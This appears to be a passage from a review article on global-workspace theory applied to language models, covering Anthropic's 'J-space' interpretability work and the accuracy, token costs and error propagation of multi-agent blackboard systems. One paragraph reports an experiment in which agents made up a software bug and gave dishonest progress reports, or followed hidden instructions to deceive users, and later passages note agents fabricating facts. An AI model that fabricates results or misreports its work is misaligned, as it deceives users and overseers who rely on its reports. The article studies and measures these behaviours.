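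In this range, the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the residual stream's variance. To estimate its capacity, the researchers added word directions one at a time until the next one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. This typically gave about 25 active words.

The J-space seems to hold a few ideas, each spread over a cluster of words. After the model had read only the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine". In a later analysis, the researchers had the model read lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any layer in the range. With unrelated words, only about six of those already read were present at any moment, and only one or two at any single layer. With words from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the first few items, including those the model had not reached yet. When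 a list changed from animals to colours, most of the animal words disappeared after a single colour.

### How far it is a competition between specialists

Wide availability is the best-supported part of the comparison with a workspace. The blocks that compute at each position amplify word directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Attention heads copy information between positions, and a small group of them relays J-space content especially faithfully. When the researchers switched off the 1% of heads that did this best, the model reported an injected concept in 9% of trials, down from 54%, but its most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions.

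A layer can broadcast content to later layers, at the same position and at later positions, but not directly to earlier layers. In the failing-server example, the change tracker lost the first cycle, read the winning entry and then searched its records again. An early layer of Claude cannot do this, because it has already run by the time a later layer produces the useful finding. To put the finding through every layer again, the model has to write a token and read it back in, which loses most of the detail. The brain's workspace instead relies on loops that can hold content without putting it into words.

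Gurnee and colleagues also have not shown that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules with their own functions. In He and Wu's small networks, the experimenters knew which module had sent each message and what records the receiver held, but nobody has comparable information about Claude.

No one has found a rule that determines which concepts enter the J-space, and it is unknown whether anything like bids and scores precedes their entry. Some selection does occur, because the same text produces different J-space contents depending on the question. For a sentence whose next word should be an adjective, the lens showed "adjective" when the model was asked for the word's part of speech, but not when it was asked for the word itself, even though it supplied an adjective.

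Two experiments address competition more directly. In the first, the researchers replaced a country's name with a numerical blend of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They varied the blend from entirely one country to entirely the other, for 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the model's state changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about layer 38, the state stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other as the blend changed, as we would expect if the model had something like the brain's ignition.

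The contest here is between two readings of one word, which need not come from rival modules. The switch also appears when the researchers measure the whole state without the lens, although it sharpens somewhat sooner in the J-space. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the boundary is at layer 38 than that entering the J-space settles the contest.

The second experiment gave the model two mental tasks at once. The model could hold two concepts at the same position, but it had difficulty doing a multi-step calculation while holding an unrelated concept. This suggests a shared limit that depends on how demanding the tasks are. This limit is less strict than that of a workspace with room for only one entry.

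### The tests that neuroscientists asked for

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two founders of the neuronal version of the theory. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), calls the discovery a landmark, but their first draft listed experiments still missing. They discussed these with the Anthropic team while the paper was being revised, and some of the results arrived in time for the final commentary.

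| Test | What it asks | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Graded strength | Does a concept switch on at a threshold as its input, such as an image's contrast, gets stronger? | The team tested blended words instead and found an abrupt switch |
| Two tasks at once | Does holding one content obstruct another? | Arithmetic gets moderately worse |
| Local and global patterns | Can the model follow the pattern of a whole sequence when neighbouring items suggest something else? | None reported |
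| Trace conditioning | Can it link two items across a gap? | In preliminary tests, suppressing the J-space impaired links across longer gaps but not between neighbours |
| Inclusion and exclusion | Can it deliberately avoid naming an implied concept? | Removing the concept from the early J-space layers made failures about five times as common, but hardly affected naming |
| Error monitoring | Does the J-space register confidence and mistakes? | "Damn" and words for failure appear when the model fails to suppress a thought |

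The inclusion and exclusion test gives the most specific result in this table. The model reads a passage about croissants and the Louvre, which implies France, and is told either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the early J-space content mainly hurt the second task, where the model had to hold back the obvious answer. If the removal had simply damaged the model's grasp of the passage, both tasks should have suffered.

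The evidence for error monitoring is weaker than it looks, because Gurnee and colleagues have not shown that failing to suppress a thought causes "damn" to appear. The instruction to suppress the thought might produce the word whether or not the model succeeds.

Some differences would remain even if every test succeeded. Dehaene and Naccache note that the brain's workspace is active even without input, whereas a transformer only responds to input. They had also predicted that a workspace would consist of dedicated neurons with long-range connections, but the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model's processing. They regard this difference as an implementation detail.

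### Whether a search for words can test the theory

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that a method based on verbalisability cannot test global workspace theory. In the theory, speech is only one of many processes that receive a broadcast. The lens selects patterns by their effect on words, so it would miss content that reached every process except speech. It also cannot show that Claude's workspace is mainly verbal, since it detects only verbal content.

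The objection has less force against the other results, because the lens does not guarantee them. Patterns chosen for their effect on words might have played no part in two-step reasoning, or might have been used in answering only one kind of question. The comparison with the rest of the state could also have had the opposite result. The naming task is the most vulnerable to Hoel's charge, because it chooses patterns for their effect on the model's verbal output and then tests them through that same output.

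If silent reasoning uses the same patterns as speech, training a model on what it would say if interrupted should also change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction by inserting a request to reflect into transcripts of Haiku 4.5 at work and training the model only on the reflections, which drew on written ethical principles. They then tested the model, without the request, on 27 transcripts in which an agent had made up a software bug and had to report on its progress. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model at 0.25. On a second test, which used hidden instructions to deceive users, training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the directions raised it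 to 0.23, reversing a little over half of the improvement.

For a more independent test, researchers could identify the most widely broadcast patterns by counting how many later components read them, without reference to words, and then check whether the model can report them. Gurnee and colleagues came closer to this by using features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate method that breaks the model's states into recurring patterns. The features most closely aligned with the J-space were also the most strongly amplified. In some layers they were amplified more than the word directions, which the researchers take as a sign that the lens only partly captures the underlying structure.

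The philosopher Tim Bayne raises a different problem: "workspace" has no formal definition. Whether Claude has one therefore depends on which list of properties an evaluator chooses. Gurnee and colleagues require that the contents be reportable, controllable, used in reasoning, usable for many tasks, and selective. The J-space does reasonably well on all five. Tait and colleagues' six markers also require modules that work concurrently, which is unproven in Claude, and a deliberate limit on capacity. Gurnee and colleagues measured a limit, but nobody designed it. However, Tait and colleagues rated goal-dependent selection as absent from bare models, and the adjective experiment is evidence against that rating.

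An appendix to the Anthropic paper formally defines the J-space and gives a way to measure how close two candidate workspaces are. The distance depends on how well each approximates the states a model actually produces. Researchers can use this distance to compare methods, but it doesn't settle what a set of patterns must do to count as a workspace.

### Nine models that also read images

Anthropic published its code, and researchers at two London universities have applied the approach to models from other companies. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) studied nine vision-language models (which take both images and text) from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families. They fitted one lens to the part of each model that processes the image and another to the part that produces text. Both lenses translate internal states into the same vocabulary, so the researchers could follow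 a concept from a patch of the image to the answer.

They first tested whether a question determines which concepts become readable. For each of 100 photographs, they chose three visible objects and wrote a question about each one without naming it. Selection counted as successful if the right object ranked above the other two for all three questions at the same layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this almost never happened in the early text layers, but the rate rose sharply in the range they identified as the workspace. The rise was much smaller with a plain grey image, so the questions alone do not explain the result.

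The other models showed a broadly similar pattern, but the boundaries of the workspace were less consistent. The geometry of the word directions changed at about the point where the workspace seemed to begin in the Qwen and DeepSeek models, but stayed much the same through most of the text layers in Gemma. Huang and Wang placed the boundaries partly by where concepts became readable, so the rise in readability inside them is not fully independent evidence.

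Huang and Wang's swaps support part of the Anthropic result and complicate the rest. In one example, the model sees a Canadian flag and must name the country's capital. Exchanging only the directions for "Canada" and "Australia", as Gurnee and colleagues would, left the answer at Ottawa. Huang and Wang then described each country with 25 word directions and replaced the whole part of the model's state that those directions describe with the corresponding part from a run with the Australian flag. This changed the answer to Canberra. Over many pairs of flags, swapping with even five well-chosen directions per country redirected nearly every answer about capitals, while using a set of about eight word forms, such as "Canada" and "Canadian", redirected fewer than half.

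The more effective sets were not always easy to read. For the Canadian flag, the five most heavily weighted directions included "maple", which the lens ranked 116th, and "bc", which it ranked 7,376th. Someone who read only the top of the lens's ranking would have missed part of the pattern that controlled the answer.

Huang and Wang also tested whether the country-related part of the model's state is sufficient and necessary for the right answer. For sufficiency, they ran the model on a grey image, inserted that part from the run with the flag, and checked whether the right capital returned. For necessity, they removed it from the run with the flag and checked whether the answer failed. With 35 directions, inserting that part restored about 85% of the answers. It was both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of cases.

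In most cases, then, the model could use the country concept when it was supplied, but could also reach the capital without that part of its state. Other components probably carried enough information for the answer. In all three families, larger models depended on the selected part for a smaller share of their answers.

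## How well language-model agents perform on a blackboard

When the modules are separate language-model agents, designers can build the shared workspace and test the team against a single model on the same questions. The test is fair only if it also compares how many tokens each uses, because a team that reads and writes several times as much as one model has more chances to find the answer, with or without a blackboard.

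### LbMAS: a new team for each question

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, built a system called LbMAS that answers exam-style questions. A language model first reads the question and invents one to three experts who could help, with a short description of each. They join five standing agents:

- The planner proposes steps and splits hard questions into parts.
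- The critic points out messages it considers wrong.
- The conflict-resolver names agents whose messages contradict each other.
- The cleaner removes useless or repeated messages.
- The decider gives the answer once it judges that the board contains enough.

Each agent runs on one of two models, picked at random: Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B. Both date from 2024.

The controller is also a language model. In each round it reads the question, the board and the agents' descriptions, then lists the agents that should act next, without giving salience scores. Each chosen agent reads the whole public board and adds a message. Agents that contradict each other can debate in a private area before posting revised messages on the public board. The agents have no memory apart from the board, so none of them can use a message after the cleaner deletes it.

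The rounds end when the decider answers, or after four. Han and Zhang compared the decider's answer with a final vote, in which every agent gives an answer and the system picks the one most similar to the rest:

*V*(*a*ᵢ) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ sim(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)

Suppose five agents answer 12, 12, 12, 15 and 15, and similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Each 12 scores 2 and each 15 scores 1, so 12 wins, as it would in a majority vote. The choice between the decider and the vote made little difference to the average over six tests (81.68 and 81.65), probably because all the voters had read the same board.

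### Where the gain comes from

The table compares LbMAS with each model working alone and reasoning step by step. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of questions.

| Test | Questions | Llama alone | Qwen alone | LbMAS | LbMAS minus Qwen, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1,140 | 81.31 | 84.82 | 85.35 | +6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,172 | 92.74 | 92.74 | 93.43 | +8 |
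| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 35.35 | 44.94 | 54.04 | +18 |
| BBH (working out dates) | 250 | 81.20 | 87.20 | 90.00 | +7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 500 | 62.20 | 76.40 | 72.80 | −18 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 94.84 | 94.46 | 94.46 | 0 |
| Average | | 74.60 | 80.09 | 81.68 | |

Han and Zhang report that LbMAS scores an average of 4.33 points higher than single models. That figure compares it with the mean of Llama and Qwen. Against Qwen, the stronger of the two, the gain is 1.59 points, and nearly all of it comes from GPQA. The average gives every test equal weight, even though GPQA has far fewer questions than MATH. LbMAS's 18 extra correct answers on GPQA therefore add 9.1 points to its score on that test, while its 18 fewer on MATH subtract only 3.6. Over all 4,579 questions, LbMAS answered about 21 more correctly than Qwen, a gain of less than half a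 point. The GPQA result is also uncertain, because the standard error of the difference between two independent runs at these scores is about 5 points.

The loss on MATH comes from mixing the models. When every agent ran on Qwen, LbMAS scored 78.6, which is 2.2 points above Qwen alone. Replacing some of those agents with Llama lowered the score by 5.8 points. When every agent ran on Llama, LbMAS scored 58.4, below Llama alone. On GPQA, however, the mixed system scored higher than LbMAS running entirely on either model.

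Han and Zhang leave out an important comparison, a majority vote among several step-by-step answers from Qwen. Such a vote would also use extra tokens, but it needs no blackboard. The majority vote they do include scores only 36.0 on MATH, about what the two models get when they answer directly without reasoning in steps. Without the missing comparison, the small gains can't be attributed to the shared store.

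### Agreement is a poor guide to correctness

All the agents agreed on 89.8% of MMLU questions, 52.5% of GPQA questions and 29.4% of MATH questions. LbMAS answered only 85.35% of the MMLU questions correctly, so the agents all agreed on a wrong answer for at least 4.4% of them, or about 50 questions. On MATH, by contrast, LbMAS answered at least 43% of the questions correctly without full agreement. Some of that disagreement may be trivial, because some MATH answers are formulas, and two agents can write the same formula differently.

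More discussion did not reliably help. Raising the round limit from two to eight left MMLU at about 84.2, lowered GPQA from 52.0 to 51.0 and raised MATH from 72.8 to 74.8, after a dip at six rounds. The decider usually stopped the process after about three rounds anyway.

### The cost of reading the board

Han and Zhang counted the tokens used on the 500 MATH questions. Before answering anything, three of the rival systems in the table also use tokens on example questions to search for a good arrangement of agents.

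| System | Tokens for the search | Tokens for the answers | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPersona | none | 2.2 million | 2.2 million | 65.8 |
| LbMAS | none | 4.7 million | 4.7 million | 72.6 |
| GPTSwarm | 2.4 million | 3.0 million | 5.4 million | 67.3 |
| ChatEval | none | 5.5 million | 5.5 million | 70.2 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | none | 8.3 million | 8.3 million | 60.4 |
| MaAS | 6.9 million | 6.2 million | 13.0 million | 70.8 |
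| AFlow | 14.6 million | 2.1 million | 16.7 million | 69.3 |

LbMAS uses about 9,400 tokens per question. AFlow uses about 4,200 after a one-time search, so its total is lower after roughly 2,800 questions. Han and Zhang don't give a token count for Qwen alone, which a buyer would most want to know.

Most of the tokens go on reading. Suppose *n* agents each post *m* tokens per round for *R* rounds, and everyone reads everything from earlier rounds. They write *nmR* tokens and read

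*n*²*m* × *R*(*R* − 1)/2

Eight agents that each post one 300-token message per round for four rounds write 9,600 tokens and read 115,200. If a controller picks only three agents per round, the team writes 3,600 tokens and reads 16,200, and the controller reads another 5,400, which reduces the total to about a fifth.

When Han and Zhang removed the controller from LbMAS and let each agent decide whether to respond, token use rose from 4.7 million to 13.9 million on MATH and from 5.1 million to 18.8 million on MMLU. Accuracy changed by half a point or less, so there's no sign that the controller improved the answers.

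The same imbalance appears outside exam questions. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) compared agent teams that control a simulated factory. Input made up 92–98% of all tokens, because every model call included the factory's state and the conversation so far. A more structured format can reduce token use. In the PatchBoard experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that a plain blackboard used many more tokens per solved task than one with structured entries, and that removing PatchBoard's own schema and structured edits more than doubled its tokens per solved task.

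### Helpers that volunteer

In LbMAS, every agent sees the same question and the same board. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which agents know different things. The system has to answer a question by writing a program that uses data from a large collection of files, without being told which files are relevant.

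1. Before any question arrives, a language model sorts the files into groups by name. Each group gets a file agent, which inspects its files and works out how to load and process them.
2. A main agent receives the question. In up to ten actions, it can plan, reason, run code, ask for help or submit its program.
3. To ask for help, it posts a request on the blackboard without naming a recipient.
4. Each file agent decides whether its files are relevant, and an agent that searches the web decides whether it can help. Those that volunteer reply with advice, which for a file agent includes the file names, loading instructions and samples of the data.

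The helpers reply on a separate board that only the main agent can read, so they don't influence each other. In one case, three of eight helpers replied, and their files together contained everything needed to answer the question.

The closest competing method used the same helpers, but the main agent managed them and called them by name. Another method retrieved the five files that best matched the question, and a third put all the files into one prompt. The table gives the average percentage score over three tests.

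| Model | All files in the prompt | Retrieval | Manager | Blackboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 1.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.7 | 18.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 4.1 | 23.0 | 27.6 | 31.4 |

Salemi and colleagues report gains of 13% to 57% over the best rival. These figures are relative, and the 57% comes from the weakest model, which still failed more than nine times in ten. In percentage points, the gains range from 2.0 to 4.5. They are modest but consistent across four models, which makes them better evidence for a blackboard than the LbMAS averages.

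Volunteering probably helps because a manager has to guess what each helper knows. Suppose three of eight helpers hold the necessary files. If the manager has an 80% chance of recognising each of the three, it calls all of them 51% of the time. If each helper has inspected its own files and has a 95% chance of recognising a relevant request, all three reply 86% of the time. However, eight helpers then read every request instead of three, and some will volunteer useless files.

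A manager's guesses should get worse as the collection grows, and the results roughly fit this. On the astronomy questions, with 1,556 files, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 8.5% to 18.0% with the blackboard. (Salemi and colleagues call this a 211% improvement, but it works out to 112%.) Finding the right files may not fully explain the gain, however. On the wildfire questions, the blackboard was less accurate than the manager at identifying files but gave better answers.

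On a sample of 50 questions, the blackboard took about as long as the other systems but cost 1.8 times as much as the manager. Since it produced about 19% more correct answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro, each correct answer cost roughly 1.5 times as much. Nobody tested how well the manager would do with the same budget, for example by calling more helpers or making a second attempt.

Letting agents volunteer had no such benefit in LbMAS, where it tripled or quadrupled token use without changing accuracy. The LbMAS agents had no knowledge of their own that a controller could overlook.

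### The same budget for one agent and for a team

Several studies from 2026 give single agents and teams equal budgets. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), single agents matched or beat teams that could spend the same number of tokens on reasoning. The questions required several connected steps. The explanation offered there is an inequality from information theory. If an agent writes a message *M* from a context *C*, and *A* is the correct answer, then

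*I*(*A*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *C*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can lose information about the answer but can't add any that the context lacked. A single agent that reads the full context avoids the loss. A team can still win when the context is so long or cluttered that one agent uses it badly.

A team can also win when no agent has the full context. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, tested this with recent Qwen models. They convert a team's tokens into the number *n* of independent agents that the same tokens would pay for, then compare the team with one agent, with a majority vote of *n* agents, and with pass@*n*. Pass@*n* counts a question as solved if any of the *n* agents gets it right, so no method of choosing among their answers can do better. If each agent is right with probability *p*, independently of the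 others, then

pass@*n* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When every agent sees all the facts, each agent's chance *p* of solving the task alone might be 0.6. The chance that at least one of five separate agents succeeds is then 99%, which leaves a team almost no room to do better. When each agent holds only a fraction of the facts, *p* might be 0.05 and the chance for five separate agents falls to 23%, which a team that pools the facts can easily beat.

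Results from He and colleagues follow this pattern. On tasks where all agents had the same information, existing team methods did not beat a majority vote with the same budget. On tasks where the facts were divided among agents, teams whose members simply forwarded what they knew exceeded pass@*n* at all three model sizes, by about a third with a 27-billion-parameter model. Passing on facts helped more than passing on opinions, and the researchers concluded that arguments mislead. They therefore designed one blackboard that accepts only facts and another that lets an agent post an analysis only after it has read every fact.

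Their budget counts only the tokens that agents write, which favours designs in which agents read a lot. Reading accounted for 78% of LbMAS's tokens on MATH. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) instead counts a message of *m* tokens as about 2*m*, once for the writer and once for the reader. On a blackboard with *n* readers, the same message would count as (*n* + 1)*m* tokens, and more if they reread the board in every round.

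### What 260 configurations show about topology

Kim, Gu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, none of them a blackboard. In the independent team, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without checking them. In the centralised team, a manager divides the work and checks the results. The decentralised team, in which all agents debate with each other, is the closest to a board that everyone reads. The hybrid team has a manager and some direct exchange between workers.

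| Design | Success rate | Turns per task | Trace-level error amplification | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The amplification factors measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the tokens in the agents' records. A factor of 17.2 therefore does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The last column, calculated from the success rates, shows how much more often each design failed. The largest ratio there is 1.18, and Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The amplification factor had no significant effect of its own on success once their statistical model included the other measures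 of coordination.

The effect of using a team varied by task far more than the average suggests. On financial analysis, the centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because separate agents could study news, official filings and company operations at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, the single agent scored 56.8%, while the teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. Each crafting step in that task depends on the previous one. In one example, the team assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

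Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is a rule of thumb at best, because the corresponding term in their model is no longer a confirmed effect when the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same test. There are also exceptions in both directions. On office tasks, the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time and the decentralised team did slightly better, while on command-line tasks the single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time and the centralised team did worse. If the rule does hold, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks as models improve. The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are already at least a generation old.

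Their token accounting is also unclear. They say all designs used the same total number of reasoning tokens, yet they report that the single agent had about three times as many successes per token as the centralised team, with almost the same success rate. Both can be true only if the two figures count different tokens.

Coordination takes more work in large teams. Kim and colleagues estimate about 157 turns for ten agents by extrapolating a curve fitted to smaller teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in web development, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, while total use kept rising as the team grew.

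### Which failures a shared store can prevent

A blackboard can fix a team's problems only if they come from missing information. Cemri and colleagues (2025) offer a way to check this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which presents a list of 14 types of failure called MAST. They derived the list from 150 records of teams at work, then collected more than 1,600 labelled records from seven frameworks. Experts who labelled the same records agreed closely.

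The failures that a shared store addresses most directly are rare. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists a breakdown in which agents withheld information in 0.8% of failures, ignored another agent's input in 1.9%, lost the conversation history in 2.8% and restarted the conversation in 2.2%, for a total of 7.7%. Much more often, agents repeated steps they had already completed (15.7%), acted inconsistently with their own reasoning (13.2%) or disobeyed the task description (11.8%). An agent that ignores its instructions will probably also ignore a blackboard. Missing, incomplete or incorrect verification accounted for another 17.3%.

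These shares can't be applied directly to teams without a shared store. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the agent teams studied for MAST had a common workspace and a common manager, which may be why withheld information was so rare. The paper also finds that repeated steps and lost history depend on a shared process and do not arise in this form when each agent keeps its own context. A shared store can therefore cause failures other than passing on false entries.

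### Choosing a design

| Property of the task | Best design | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One agent can read everything, and each step depends on the last | Single agent | Minecraft planning; reasoning in several steps at equal budgets |
| The parts are independent, and it is clear who should do each | Manager with workers | Financial analysis |
| The steps and their order are known, and a program can check each result | Pipeline | Mostly reasoning from the design |
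| Knowledge is divided, and nobody knows who holds the relevant part | Blackboard | Data in large file collections; tasks with divided facts |

The case for pipelines is the least tested of the four. In a pipeline, each agent receives only the previous agent's result, so agents don't have to keep rereading a shared board, but the system depends on checks between steps. In one forecasting case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), later stages accepted weak evidence from earlier ones and committed to a confident probability. In another case, which used open discussion, criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. These are single cases, so they illustrate the risks but don't measure them.

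The evidence for blackboards also lacks a test of the case where they should be most useful, in which modules have separate data and can read each other's findings. In the failing-server example, one module's finding changed what another looked for in its own data. Salemi and colleagues' helpers have separate data but cannot read each other's replies, while the agents in LbMAS read each other's messages but have no separate data. In the factory experiments, agents that communicated directly did worse when they had to diagnose a fault across the boundaries between them, because no part of the system could revise the overall plan. A shared board might have helped, but the experiments compared only a single agent, a central manager and direct communication.

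## How one wrong entry spreads through the system

A shared board lets one module's finding change what another module looks for. A wrong entry spreads the same way and can mislead modules that do their own work correctly. They may count a single observation several times, copy an answer they would otherwise have computed independently, or work on a problem that doesn't exist.

### Counting one observation several times

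Suppose releases cause one in five of the online shop's server failures. Before the system has any evidence, the odds that the 14:02 release is to blame are 1:4, a probability of 20%. The resource monitor then posts that the number of open connections began to climb just after the release. If this pattern is four times as likely when the release is to blame as when it isn't, the observation has a likelihood ratio of 4. The system updates the odds by multiplying:

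new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds become 4:4, so the probability is now 50%.

The log reader reads the broadcast and, without examining any new data, posts, "The release appears to have caused a connection leak." If the controller treats this entry as a separate finding, it multiplies the odds by 4 again, and it does so once more when the change tracker posts a similar entry.

| Entry | Odds if every entry counts | Probability | Probability if the observation counts once |
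|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1:4 | 20% | 20% |
| Resource monitor's observation | 1:1 | 50% | 50% |
| Log reader's restatement | 4:1 | 80% | 50% |
| Change tracker's restatement | 16:1 | 94% | 50% |

A later entry should multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio, given all the information the system already has. A pure restatement has a ratio of 1. If the log reader had recounted the connections and could have caught a misreading, the ratio might be 1.5, which would raise the probability from 50% to 60%.

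The controller can use provenance to count shared evidence only once, as with coalitions. Language-model agents make this harder because they can paraphrase an entry without citing it, or cite their own reasoning as the source. A strict system would therefore give no weight to an entry that cites neither a measurement nor an earlier entry.

The record matters even more when an observation turns out to be false. Suppose the connection counter was broken, so the probability should return to 20%. A system that withdraws only the resource monitor's entry divides the odds of 16:1 by 4 and gets 80%, because it still counts the two restatements as evidence. With provenance links, the system can find and withdraw all three entries.

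*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often provenance might help. A language model read the records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems and judged which kind of control would have addressed each error most directly. The answer was provenance in 20 runs. In most of these, an agent had made up a fact or a search result, and a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected it. Nobody reran the agents with the rule in place to test these judgments.

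### Copying the first answer

Suppose five modules answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is right with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five modules are right. If the other four modules copy the first answer on the board, the majority is right only when the first module is. That happens 70% of the time, so the vote is no more accurate than the first module alone.

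Copying some of the time does almost as much harm. If each of the four later modules copies the first answer half the time and otherwise works independently, the majority is right 73% of the time. Most of the benefit of having five modules is lost, even though only two of them copy on average.

Copying also makes agreement misleading. When five independent modules all give the same answer, it is right 98.6% of the time. When four have copied the first, all five always agree, but their answer is still right only 70% of the time. An overseer who sees five matching entries can't tell the two cases apart without a record of what each module had read before it answered.

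A simple remedy is to collect the modules' answers privately before any of them sees the board. This restores the 84%, but it delays the cooperation that the shared store is meant to allow. In the server example, the change tracker could not have identified the release that caused the problem until it read the log reader's entry. A designer can first collect and save private answers from the modules that already have enough evidence, and then open the board. If a module later changes its answer, the engineer can check whether it cites new evidence or just joined the majority.

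Modules can also share observations while keeping their conclusions private. Experiments on divided information by He and colleagues support this, since passing on facts helped their teams more than passing on opinions.

Keeping modules from seeing each other's answers doesn't help when they would make the same mistake anyway. Suppose all five run on one language model that always fails on the same 20% of questions. On the rest, each module is independently right 87.5% of the time, so its overall accuracy is still 70%. A private majority vote is right 79% of the time, and adding more copies can't raise that above 80%. Adding a different model raises that ceiling if the new model fails on different questions. But it can lower accuracy if the new model is weaker, as happened on the mathematics test when LbMAS mixed Llama with Qwen.

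A system can weight answers instead of counting them equally. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes a method for teams in which some agents may send arbitrary false messages. The method estimates each agent's confidence and gives more weight to messages from agents it rates as more credible. This helps only if those agents are right more often, and an overconfident agent would get too much weight. Weighting also doesn't make copied answers independent.

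### Drawing work away from the true cause

A false entry can do harm even if no module accepts it, because investigating it takes time. Suppose four modules can each make one check per cycle, and confirming the true cause takes 12 checks. If the modules have no other lead to investigate, they can confirm it in three cycles.

Now a false entry with a salience score of 0.9 appears beside the true lead, which scores 0.6. If the controller divides the checks in proportion to the scores, the true lead gets 40% of them, or 1.6 per cycle on average. Confirming it then takes 7.5 cycles. If the engineer has to act after five cycles, the system will not have found the cause in time, although it never drew a false conclusion.

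The controller can reduce this delay by assigning one module to check the new entry independently against the evidence while the other three stay on the true lead. If one check refutes the false entry, the system confirms the true cause in the fourth cycle. This approach works less well when a false entry takes many checks to refute.

Researchers met this problem when they began to connect several blackboards. In *Distributed Interpretation* (1980), Victor Lesser and Lee Erman ran Hearsay-II as a network of three nodes. Each node was a complete speech-understanding system but received only part of the recording, and the nodes exchanged high-level hypotheses such as phrases. The network could tolerate some lost messages, because a node could often rederive the missing information. A false message is harder to tolerate, because if noise leads one node to a wrong phrase with a high rating, its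 neighbours may start looking for words that fit that phrase.

Lesser and Daniel Corkill studied such effects in the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, a simulated network of blackboard systems that tracks vehicles from sensor data. They used the term "distraction" for information from one node that shifts another's attention. The data could include a "ghost" track, a false pattern that resembles a moving vehicle. A node that tracked the ghost could send its result to other nodes and draw them away from the real vehicle.

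Researchers could also vary how much priority a node in the testbed gave to work suggested by other nodes over work suggested by its own data. A node that always follows outside suggestions is easy to distract, but one that ignores them cannot use a neighbour's correct finding to interpret its own unclear data.

### When every agent reads the same false information

Experiments with language models show how much the number of readers matters. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six designs for teams of agents, using three Qwen models and questions that require facts from several documents. They either put false information in the shared task input, so that every agent that read the input received it, or gave it to only one agent, so that the others could get it only through messages.

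Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the false information was in the shared input, but by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. Downstream agents apparently ignored or corrected most errors that reached them through another agent.

When a module's error is broadcast, every module reads it directly, much as they would all read an error in the material that comes with a question. The broadcast error could have a smaller effect, though, because modules may rely more on that material than on an entry from another module.

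Mixing these models would probably not have protected a team, since all three lost accuracy when every team member read the false information. The largest model was the most accurate without it, but its teams lost 21 to 33 points with it. Adding a different model can help when the error comes from one model, but it protects less against a false document that all of them read.

The team's structure also made a large difference. A team that used rounds of feedback had the smallest drop in this comparison, from 34% to 28%. A team built from the same model but arranged as a mesh, with many direct links between agents, dropped from 38% to 8%.

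An error can grow because it reaches the final answer by several routes. Yu and colleagues estimate how strongly each agent's output changes when its input changes, multiply these estimates along each route to the final answer, and add the results across routes. They do this for four types of error at once.

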